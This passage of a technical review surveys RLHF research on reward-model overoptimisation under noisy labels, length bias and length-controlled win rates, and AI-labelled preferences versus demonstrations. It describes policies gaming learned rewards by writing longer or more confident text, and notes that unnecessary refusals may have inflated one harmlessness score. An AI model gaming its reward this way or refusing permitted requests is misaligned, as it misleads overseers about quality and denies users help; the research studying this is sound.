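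A single GPT-4 prompt, with its randomness turned off and no reversed labels, did not show overoptimisation. Win rates under this judge kept climbing, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of what human evaluators found. A researcher who relied on it would greatly overestimate how long it is safe to optimise.

The judges' consistency can explain the difference. Their accuracy can't, because the GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as a human did (65% against 66%). A single verdict differed from the majority of three others by the same kind of judge 35% of the time for people, 43% for the pool with reversed labels, 26% for the pool without them and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. A nearly deterministic judge follows a rule that a reward model can learn closely. When the same judge also marks the test, a higher reward-model score almost always means a higher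 win rate.

Random reversals hurt the reward model because the data is limited. If the labeller reverses a quarter of the choices, a true preference probability P becomes ¼ + ½P. The better answer still wins more often, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model would still rank answers correctly. But the differences shrink, so a reward gap of 2, which means an 88% preference, becomes a gap of 0.8, or a 69% preference. For pairs of nearly equal quality, each noisy comparison carries about a quarter of the information of a clean one, so 10,000 noisy comparisons are about as informative as 2,500 clean ones. That isn't far above the threshold in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although their models and data were different.

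Optimisation then selects for the errors along with the quality. Gao and colleagues work this out for a reward-model score that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, both averaging zero:

expected true reward = score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, only half of every apparent improvement is real. But under this formula, the true reward keeps rising with the score and never declines. Gao and colleagues conclude that the declines they observed must come from a different kind of noise or another cause. One possibility is a rare, badly overrated answer like the worthless one in the toy case.

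An ablation of best-of-n suggests that label noise matters. Over-optimisation appeared with the GPT-4 prompt with reversed labels, but not with the varied pool of 13 judges without reversals. The team tested reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. The simulator therefore matches the human curve partly by design, so the match isn't independent proof that inconsistency causes the human decline. Over-optimisation can also occur without noise, as Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent labels.

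*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both conditions in one set-up. The researchers used AlpacaFarm's instructions and a 1.4B policy, and treated AlpacaFarm's human-trained reward model as the true judge of quality. They trained smaller reward models on that model's labels, either clean or with 25% reversed. To reduce over-optimisation, they trained five reward models from different random seeds and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. At n = 12,500, this improved best-of-n by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using a plain average of the five scores still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

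The more cautious scores also reduced the KL penalty that PPO needed to stop over-optimisation. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse. With the cautious scores, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

Other experiments find noise less harmful, which suggests that the damage depends on how hard the method optimises. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds that reversing labels makes a reward model less confident but, up to a point, hardly changes its accuracy on held-out pairs, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on a planning task against PaLM 2-L, a Google model, fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. The SFT model scored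 47.7%.

AlpacaFarm reverses 25% of its preference labels uniformly at random, but real disagreement isn't uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that anywhere from a small fraction to nearly 50% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong, and describes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who favor responses that offer emotional validation. If many annotators share such a leaning, more data won't average it out as it does random reversals. AlpacaFarm's noise therefore imitates carelessness fairly well but represents differing values poorly.

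### From simulated labels to human judges

The simulator's rankings closely matched human rankings, with a correlation of 0.98 across all the models in the study, including OpenAI's, and 0.94 across only the models the team had trained. The first figure overstates the simulator's accuracy because it includes easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against a pretrained LLaMA.

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether a policy trained on simulated labels would please people directly. All of these scores come from human judges:

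| Policy | Labels used in training | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Human | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | Human | 51% |
| PPO | One GPT-4 prompt, no reversals | 50% |
| SFT, 10,000 demonstrations | None | 44% |
| PPO | Simulated pool, 25% reversed | 43% |

PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels gained about ten points when simulated judges scored it and nothing when people did, so it had learned preferences specific to the simulated judges. Training on consistent GPT-4 labels did better, with a 50% win rate, which converts through log odds to beating the SFT model about 56% of the time. The noise therefore made the simulator more realistic but its labels less useful for training. Training on human labels did five points better than training on GPT-4's, though that is only about two standard errors if the error bars are like those in the main table.

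Dubois and colleagues found that the simulated judges also seem to favour answers from the model they run on. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which power nine of the 13 judges, score 8 to 9 points higher in simulation than with people, while the PPO and SFT models score about 8 points lower in simulation. The other four judges run on Text-davinci-003, the reference model, so any bias toward it would lower every other model's score.

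### Longer answers, simple prompts and one small model

Preference training made answers much longer. With human labels, the average length rose from 278 characters after SFT to 565 with best-of-16 and 683 after 40 steps of PPO. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated judges did so 64% of the time. People also chose the answer containing a list 69% of the time. A later section covers how much of the win rate comes from length.

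Some of the extra text was false. The SFT model's answer to a question about who made Berlin was that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human labels wrote a paragraph of history that included the "leadership of Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was chancellor, never the city's mayor. The version trained on simulated labels invented ancient tribes and a Roman name, "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the trained models improved on faithfulness or knowledge.

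Length also explains an odd result in the main table, where people preferred a 7B model to ChatGPT. The team had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the answers averaged only 333 characters. On AlpacaEval, a similar test with a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT without the limit scored 89% and the PPO model scored 44%.

All the prompts were single instructions, mostly fairly simple, so the experiment can't show how preferences affect long conversations or difficult technical work. Every method started from the same 7B model, and a stronger one might have gained less. The same pool of at most 16 crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and judged the finished models, so it's unclear how much of the 10.8 points reflects that group's tastes.

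## How much of the gain comes from longer answers

In AlpacaFarm, PPO made answers much longer and the judges tended to prefer longer answers, so some of the measured gain over SFT might come from length alone. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length accounted for most of the rise in reward on two of their three datasets.

### Reward at equal length

The researchers started from public SFT versions of Llama 7B, trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, and ran PPO against each one. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of paragraph-length answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes determine which answer is preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of assistant replies by a model told to write a good reply or a bad one.

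To separate out the effect of length, they sorted the SFT and PPO answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the average SFT reward from the average PPO reward, then averaged these differences across buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The result is the reward gain at equal length. The rest of the total gain comes from PPO moving answers into longer buckets, where the reward model gives higher scores anyway.

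| Dataset | Mean length, SFT to PPO (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because the SFT and PPO answers there hardly overlap in length, so few length buckets contain enough of both to compare. Tripling the KL penalty kept the PPO answers shorter and raised the share to 15%, though the total gain also fell to 0.20. The Stack figure may be high because the SFT answers there were already close to the length limit, which left PPO little room to extend them.

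These shares are also based on the reward model's scores. A judge might value length less than the reward model did, which would have to be checked with win rates.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and ran PPO with a formula in its place:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer is L tokens long, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A control with no further training drew eight answers from the SFT model and returned the longest. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges compared each model with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with mean lengths in tokens in brackets.

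| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts the standard error is about two points, so the top two rows are statistically tied on every dataset. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a rule based on word count.

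On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers was longer than the answers from length-only PPO but didn't beat the SFT model, so the judges weren't just picking the longer answer. Length-only PPO must have changed the answers in some other way too. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty. Repetitive padding is improbable under the SFT model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model may end up writing more descriptive answers. Removing the penalty lowered the win rate on both datasets, which fits this explanation. On Stack, however, picking the longest of eight answers did as well as everything else, so the judges there may have been rewarding little besides length.

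The control isn't a perfect match for the length reward, which falls once an answer passes L. The control always takes the longest of eight samples, which will sometimes be a rambling answer.

One printed example shows how hard it is to tell what a judge is rewarding. A multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model chooses paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chooses iron nails and aluminium nails, then adds a paragraph explaining why a magnet can't sort glass, cups, or sand and salt.

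Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges also favor longer answers. This bias inflates the gain over SFT, but it doesn't explain the tie between the two kinds of PPO. On Stack and RLCD, both kinds produced answers of about the same length, so the bias should have helped them equally. On WebGPT, PPO with the learned reward produced answers twice as long, which should have given it an advantage, but it still only tied.

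### How reward models come to favour length

The preference data favour longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer matches the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models magnified this preference. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

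Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions during training to see why length affected the scores so much. On most pairs, the models never became confident either way. The pairs they confidently got right were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and the pairs they confidently got wrong were mostly ones where the shorter answer was preferred. When the other differences between answers are hard to learn, a weak length signal can dominate the score.

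They then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, while on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed. On Stack, PPO against the balanced reward model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. These answers beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. Standard PPO beat SFT 58% of the time, so adding the log odds implies that PPO with the balanced reward model would beat SFT about 65% of the time. A reward model can therefore produce a sizeable gain with shorter answers, if it can learn something other than length from the comparisons.

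DPO also lengthened the answers on all three datasets. But PPO didn't lengthen answers when the reward model was trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. That reward model slightly favoured shorter answers, probably because refusals are short. Longer answers are therefore unlikely to explain the large safety gains that Zheng and colleagues reported.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Longer answers often contain more information, and some of the gain over SFT remained after correcting for length in both OpenAI's Reddit experiment and the Google experiment described in the next section. But judges also reward surface features. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and the raters preferred answers with factual errors to those that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that language-model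 judges' preferences do not track more concrete measures of alignment.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used correction for answer length. The second version of AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The raw score is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer.

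1. For each instruction, record the judge's verdict and the difference in length, Δ, between the model's answer and the reference answer.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those verdicts: P(judge prefers the model) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γ ). Here θ is the model's strength relative to the reference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The scale s is the standard deviation of Δ, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, and how strongly it affects this model, ψ.
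3. Set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

Suppose θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, and ignore the difficulty term. The predicted win rate is 59% when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference and 40% when they are the same length, so this model looks better than the reference only because it writes more.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. Open models trained with preference methods lost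 the most. For example, a Mistral model trained with DPO that also used best-of-16 fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

In comparisons with SFT, the method can underrate a model that writes longer answers than the reference. If the model writes more on the instructions where it has more to say, φ absorbs some of that quality, and setting Δ to zero removes it from the score. The score also isn't fully independent of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes moving one Llama 3 model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the length it was told to aim for.

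### The same models before and after correction

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) provides the most useful test because it reports raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the same models before and after DPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a DPO result for Google's Gemma 2. The last two columns use the log-odds conversion, which is rough for scores this far from 50%.

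| Starting model | Raw, before and after DPO | Controlled, before and after DPO | Implied DPO win rate against starting model, raw | Same, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 4.6% to 15.5% | 6.2% to 18.2% | 79% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 6.2% to 12.5% | 8.4% to 15.1% | 68% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 14.7% to 24.9% | 17.1% to 26.8% | 66% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.3% to 37.9% | 26.0% to 40.3% | 64% | 66% |
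| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 38.1% to 70.4% | 51.1% to 66.9% | 79% | 66% |

Only the top two rows start from a model trained with SFT alone. The developers of the other three models had already trained them further, and Meng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Llama and Mistral models had been through RLHF.

Correcting for length hardly changes the gain in the first four rows. Llama 3 Instruct's answers got slightly shorter with DPO, from 1,899 to 1,837 characters. But DPO lengthened Gemma's answers from 1,571 to 1,900 characters, and the correction removes about half of its 32-point raw gain.

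The correction can also change which method wins. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log probability per token instead of the total. On Gemma, it trails DPO on the raw win rate (66.1% vs. 70.4%) but leads on the length-controlled win rate (73.1% vs. 66.9%). When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, a Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text and its raw win rate fell from 20.8% to 13.2%, so GPT-4 Turbo doesn't always favor longer answers.

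Length explained much of the gain for Singhal and colleagues but little of it here, plausibly because their starting models wrote much shorter answers. Their SFT models averaged 59 tokens on RLCD and 100 on WebGPT, so almost any elaboration would help, whereas Llama 3 Instruct already writes several hundred tokens. Human votes are consistent with this explanation.

### Length and formatting in human votes

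Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe Chatbot Arena's own correction for style in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression that produces the site's ratings. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. They warn that length may be correlated with quality, and that a regression on past votes can't separate the two.

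In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) ran a similar regression on about 127,000 votes from the French government's arena. An answer one standard deviation longer than the competing answer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 52%. Bold text (11.0%) and varied vocabulary (16.8%) had larger effects. Extra length mattered more among shorter answers, where it raised the odds by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones.

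Adjusting the ranking for length and formatting did not make it agree better with tests of ability. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.635 after the full adjustment. If length and formatting were pure bias, removing them should have improved the agreement, so this result doesn't support that idea. The comparison covers only 38 models, however, so it can't show that the adjustment makes the ranking worse.

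*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent human comparison of models with and without preference training. Ten AI agents each had up to six days to turn the same 30-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. Six finished with DPO or a close variant, and four stopped at SFT. In blind votes, the longer answer won 72% of the time overall, from 57% when the two were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long.

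The ratings included a style control like the one Chatbot Arena has used by default since May 2025. With this control, the six preference-trained models averaged 1,024 points and the four SFT models 940, an 84-point gap that corresponds to winning about 62% of votes. The agents also chose different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the last training stage. One SFT model outranked two of the preference-trained models.

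A second round suggests that style control can't show how much of the gain comes from longer answers. The agents received the votes on their own models and trained them further. One model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its gap to NVIDIA's own version of the assistant shrank by 172 points even with length controlled. Either the extra text contained things people wanted or the control removed too little of the effect of length. Another model gained 98 points with almost no change in length.

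### Taking length out of the reward

Developers can also correct the reward model itself so that it doesn't reward unnecessary length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can be longer without being more correct. It finds that an older model rewards verbosity, while some of the newest err in the other direction and penalise it.

Correcting the reward for length can preserve the gain without making answers longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, against a reward model using GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others drawn for the same prompt. Standard GRPO doubled the average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the reward according to length raised the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts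 where a language model judges the answers, from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Length can't explain that gain, although the judge may still have other biases.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study those other biases in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token. The average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change. But the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at the starting model's level. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score confident text highly. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases,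 and none reported enough to show that the correction hadn't shifted the problem to another bias.

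## AI-labelled preferences and the quality of the demonstrations

In AlpacaFarm, a policy trained on noisy simulated labels scored well with simulated judges but showed no gain with human ones. AI labels worked much better in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Human evaluators preferred a policy trained on a language model's labels to its SFT baseline about as often as they did a policy trained on human labels.

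A language model that can label preferences can also write demonstrations. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and Claude each as both teacher, writing demonstrations, and critic, labelling preferences, on the same prompts. They found that SFT on the stronger model's demonstrations was at least as good as training on its preferences.

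### PaLM 2 as the labeller

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, Google's main family of language models in 2023. They trained all the policies and reward models starting from the smallest version, Extra Small (XS), and used a much larger version, Large (L), to label the preferences. Google had tuned the labeller to follow instructions but had not trained it with reinforcement learning.

The experiments covered three tasks. OpenAI's Reddit summarisation task had about 92,000 comparisons, and the helpful and harmless dialogue tasks each had more than 40,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons. For dialogue, the SFT baseline was simply the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS.

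The human-labelled and AI-labelled reward models learned from the same pairs of answers, so only the labels differed. PaLM 2 L labelled each pair in three steps:

1. The prompt describes the task, shows both answers and asks the model to reason about which is better. (For harmlessness, two worked examples took the place of the reasoning.)
2. The researchers add this reasoning to the prompt and read off the probabilities the model gives to the tokens "1" and "2".
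3. They repeat the process with the answers in the opposite order and average the two results.

Each label is a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, averaged over both orders of the two answers. The averaging is there because language models often favour an answer for its position. PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so for 56%. Averaging turns many of these cases into a nearly even label, which gives the reward model little information but doesn't mislead it much.

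With the best prompts, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement that OpenAI measured between people. The comparison favours the model, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was very confident, which are easier to judge.

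The last stage used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, with a KL penalty. Three human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers to each of about 2,000 prompts, with no ties allowed.

### Human and AI labels against the same baseline

The table gives head-to-head win rates from human evaluators. The "equal length" columns apply a length correction like OpenAI's.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
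|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels on these two tasks is statistically significant. The AI-labelled reward models were worse at predicting human choices on held-out pairs (74% against 79% for summaries, 68% against 76% for helpfulness), yet the policies trained against them did as well. Accuracy on held-out pairs evidently doesn't closely predict how useful a reward model will be.

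Lee and colleagues also trained two policies that differed only in the labeller's prompt. The prompt whose labels agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%) produced the better policy, which won 59% of direct comparisons. But that policy's reward model was less accurate, at 74.2% against 77.9%.

On harmless dialogue, however, RLAIF did better than RLHF. Evaluators judged each answer on its own as harmful or harmless, because many pairs were equally safe. The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time, the RLHF model's 76% and the RLAIF model's 88%. The difference between RLHF and RLAIF is statistically significant. One possible reason is that a single model with a fixed prompt applies the same idea of harm to every pair, while annotators' ideas of harm differ. However, unnecessary refusals also count as harmless, so they could account for part of RLAIF's 12-point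 lead.

The demonstrations were summaries written by Reddit users. Evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to them 79% of the time, and the RLHF policy's 80% of the time. By a log-odds estimate, the SFT model beat the demonstrations about 60% of the time, whereas OpenAI's large SFT model did so only 43% of the time. Google's baseline was therefore stronger than OpenAI's, and training on preferences still improved on it.

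### The length check and a dataset with no gain

Length accounts for much of the result on summaries. The RLAIF and RLHF summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for SFT. At equal length, the RLHF win rate falls from 73% to 61%, which removes more than half of the advantage in log odds. OpenAI had attributed about a third of its gap to length. On helpful dialogue, correcting for length removes only about a fifth of the advantage. On harmless dialogue, the correction slightly raises the RLHF and RLAIF rates, to 78% and 91%.

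After the correction, the gain is 59% to 61% across the two tasks. AlpacaFarm's human results imply a similar gain of roughly 61%, though they were not corrected for length.

Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, which doesn't appear among the headline results. On that data, neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on SFT after they corrected for length. They mention this in only one sentence, but it matters because the tasks in the table are the ones where a gain remained, so the average gain over all the preference data they tried would be lower. The human labels on that dataset were also no more useful than PaLM 2's.

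### Labellers no stronger than the policy

Lee and colleagues tested whether RLAIF only passes on the abilities of a bigger model by repeating the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS, a labeller the same size as the policy. XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, and the reward model trained on its labels reached 66.4% accuracy. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to SFT 68% of the time (59% at equal length). The 68% win rate was three points lower than with PaLM 2 L's labels, but the difference was not significant.

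They then removed the reward model altogether. In this variant, direct RLAIF, the labelling model scores every answer during reinforcement learning. It sees the prompt and one answer, and the researchers read off the probability it gives to each score from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of those scores weighted by their probabilities:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

They rescale this to between −1 and 1. A separate reward model learns from the starting policy's answers and becomes less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like them. Direct scoring avoids this problem but requires running a full language model on every training answer.

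| Summaries, labels or scores from PaLM 2 XS | Win rate | Equal length |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF with a reward model, against SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF, against SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Direct RLAIF, against RLAIF with a reward model | 60% | 56% |

On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat SFT 66% of the time. The scoring model and the starting policy were the same model, so no stronger model was involved. A model can improve this way if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. In the first section's toy case, an SFT model that could tell the two answers apart could use its own scores to produce good answers more often.

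Other researchers have found that the size of the labeller matters little, at least for weak policies. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), weak, moderate and strong AI labellers improved OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, by nearly the same amount.

### The same prompts for answers or for feedback

Lee and colleagues did not train an SFT model on PaLM 2 L's own summaries, so we can't tell whether training on its 92,000 labels helped more than training on 92,000 of its summaries would have. Sharma and colleagues ran that kind of control with other models.

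Their prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT and chose to share. Keeping only the single-turn exchanges left about 46,000 prompts with answers by GPT-3.5. The researchers then had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They fine-tuned a range of open pretrained models, among them Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek, in two ways:

- SFT only: the model trains on one teacher's answers to all the prompts.
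- SFT, then AI feedback: the model trains on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, the critic compares two answers to each prompt, and DPO trains on the comparisons.

Using only 10% of the prompts for SFT puts the second method at little disadvantage, because with Llama 7B, SFT on a tenth of the prompts did almost as well as SFT on all of them.

The team made another choice that helped AI feedback. The SFT model normally writes both answers in a pair, but here the teacher wrote one of them, because this gave better policies. The team tested the policies on the first version of AlpacaEval, with text-davinci-003 as the reference. The judge always used the same model and prompt as the critic.

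AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten points on most base models when GPT-3.5 was the teacher and GPT-4 was the critic. Gains were similar with Claude as the critic. Llama 7B with GPT-4 feedback was the exception and improved much less.

However, SFT on answers from GPT-4, the critic, matched or beat the full two-stage pipeline on every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations for the pipeline's first stage, the feedback stage added little or nothing to SFT on its answers alone. The result was the same for Llama 7B when Claude was both demonstrator and critic.

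The clearest figures are for Mistral 7B. Starting from SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, DPO with GPT-4 feedback gained 14.4 points, while SFT on GPT-4's answers gained about 20. The team also tried PPO with a reward model, but the best of five settings gained only 3.4 points. They attributed this to a limited compute budget, which is plausible because PPO beat DPO in the larger comparisons covered earlier.

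Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback are "virtually entirely" due to a weak teacher, but their design supports a somewhat weaker claim. As they point out, using the critic as the judge should favour AI feedback, because the policy is trained on the preferences of the model that judges it. But it also favours SFT on the critic's answers. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges seemed to prefer answers from the model they ran on, and a student trained on 46,000 GPT-4 answers will write like GPT-4. No people judged the models, and AlpacaEval did not yet correct for length. A better teacher probably does shrink the gain from preferences, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

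### A bandit with 100 answers

The same paper uses a bandit problem to explain how imitation could beat feedback. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one action from a fixed set and receives a reward that depends only on that action. Here, the actions stand for possible answers to one prompt.

1. There are 100 actions, sorted from the lowest true reward to the highest.
2. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile. A weak student mostly picks actions around the 40th.
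3. For SFT, the teacher supplies 500,000 actions and the student learns to copy their distribution.
4. For AI feedback, the student supplies 500,000 pairs of actions, and the true reward decides which one of each pair is better.
5. The researchers fit a reward function to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The trained policy is then the exact solution from the first section, with β = 0.1.

The SFT policy earns the higher average reward. AI feedback improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher, even though the critic's labels are perfect.

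A simplified version shows why. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve centred on position m with standard deviation s, and the reward rises by k with each position. Multiplying by exp(reward / β), as the exact solution does, moves the centre of the curve and leaves its width unchanged:

new centre = m + k × s² / β

With m = 40, s = 5, k = 0.025 and β = 0.1, the student's centre moves from 40 to about 46, while the teacher is at 80. In theory, lowering β to about 0.016 would close the gap. But the reward function has to be learned from the student's own answers, and even the best of a million draws from the student's original distribution lands around 64. The fitted reward beyond that point is a guess, and a small β magnifies its errors. Researchers call this an exploration problem, since the training data contains no excellent answers for the method to reinforce.

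The formula also shows when feedback would beat SFT. The shift grows with s², so a student whose answers vary more in quality has more to gain, as the AlpacaFarm section found for fine-tuning on preferred answers. If the student sometimes picked actions above the 80th percentile, feedback could take it past the teacher, while SFT could only match the teacher. Feedback also leaves a narrower spread of answers. Sharma and colleagues note that this matters more for the average reward, which one terrible answer can drag down, than for a win rate, where a terrible answer counts as one loss.

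The bandit doesn't match the main experiment, where one answer in every pair came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the comparisons therefore did contain excellent answers, and feedback still added almost nothing. Redundancy is a more likely explanation here. Both methods trained the student on GPT-4's answers to nearly all of the prompts, and if GPT-4 usually preferred its own answer to the student's, the labels added little information beyond those answers.

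### Whose answers the critic compares

Llama 7B may have gained little from feedback because its answers were too poor to make informative comparisons, or because the model could not learn much from such comparisons. Sharma and colleagues tested this by training Llama 7B on comparisons that included Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on comparisons that included Llama 7B's. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, each with a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

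| Source of the compared answers | Llama 7B after DPO | Mistral 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6% | 71.1% |

Changing the base model moved the win rate by more than 23 points, while changing the source of the answers moved it by 2.6 points for both models, about one standard error of the difference. The researchers suggest that preference training can make better use of some pretrained models' internal representations than others'.

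Two details weaken the test. The other answer in each pair always came from the teacher, GPT-3.5, so the swap changed only one answer per pair. The table also shows final scores instead of gains, and part of Mistral's lead must have existed before DPO began. If the 71.1% comes from the same run as the 14.4-point gain, Mistral's SFT model started near 57%. The difference in log odds then implies that the DPO model would beat the SFT model about 65% of the time. This is close to the 63% of the time that human evaluators preferred RLAIF to SFT in Google's study of helpful dialogue.

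### Demonstrations by people

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People who write demonstrations at scale may lack the incentive or knowledge to write detailed answers, but may still prefer such answers when they see them. A reward model can then recover the difference between what annotators write and what they prefer. Comparing answers also takes people less effort than writing them, but this advantage may disappear when a language model does the labelling, because it can use more compute to read two long answers than to write one.

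The argument is plausible, and it fits the terse demonstrations of InstructGPT's labellers and the uneven writing that Meta reported among its annotators.

Neither of these tests it directly, though, and Sharma and colleagues used no human-written demonstrations. AlpacaFarm is the closest to a mixed case, because a model, text-davinci-003, wrote the demonstrations and people labelled the preferences. PPO still gained 10.8 points there and ended above text-davinci-003 itself, so good model-written demonstrations did not remove the gain when people labelled the preferences.

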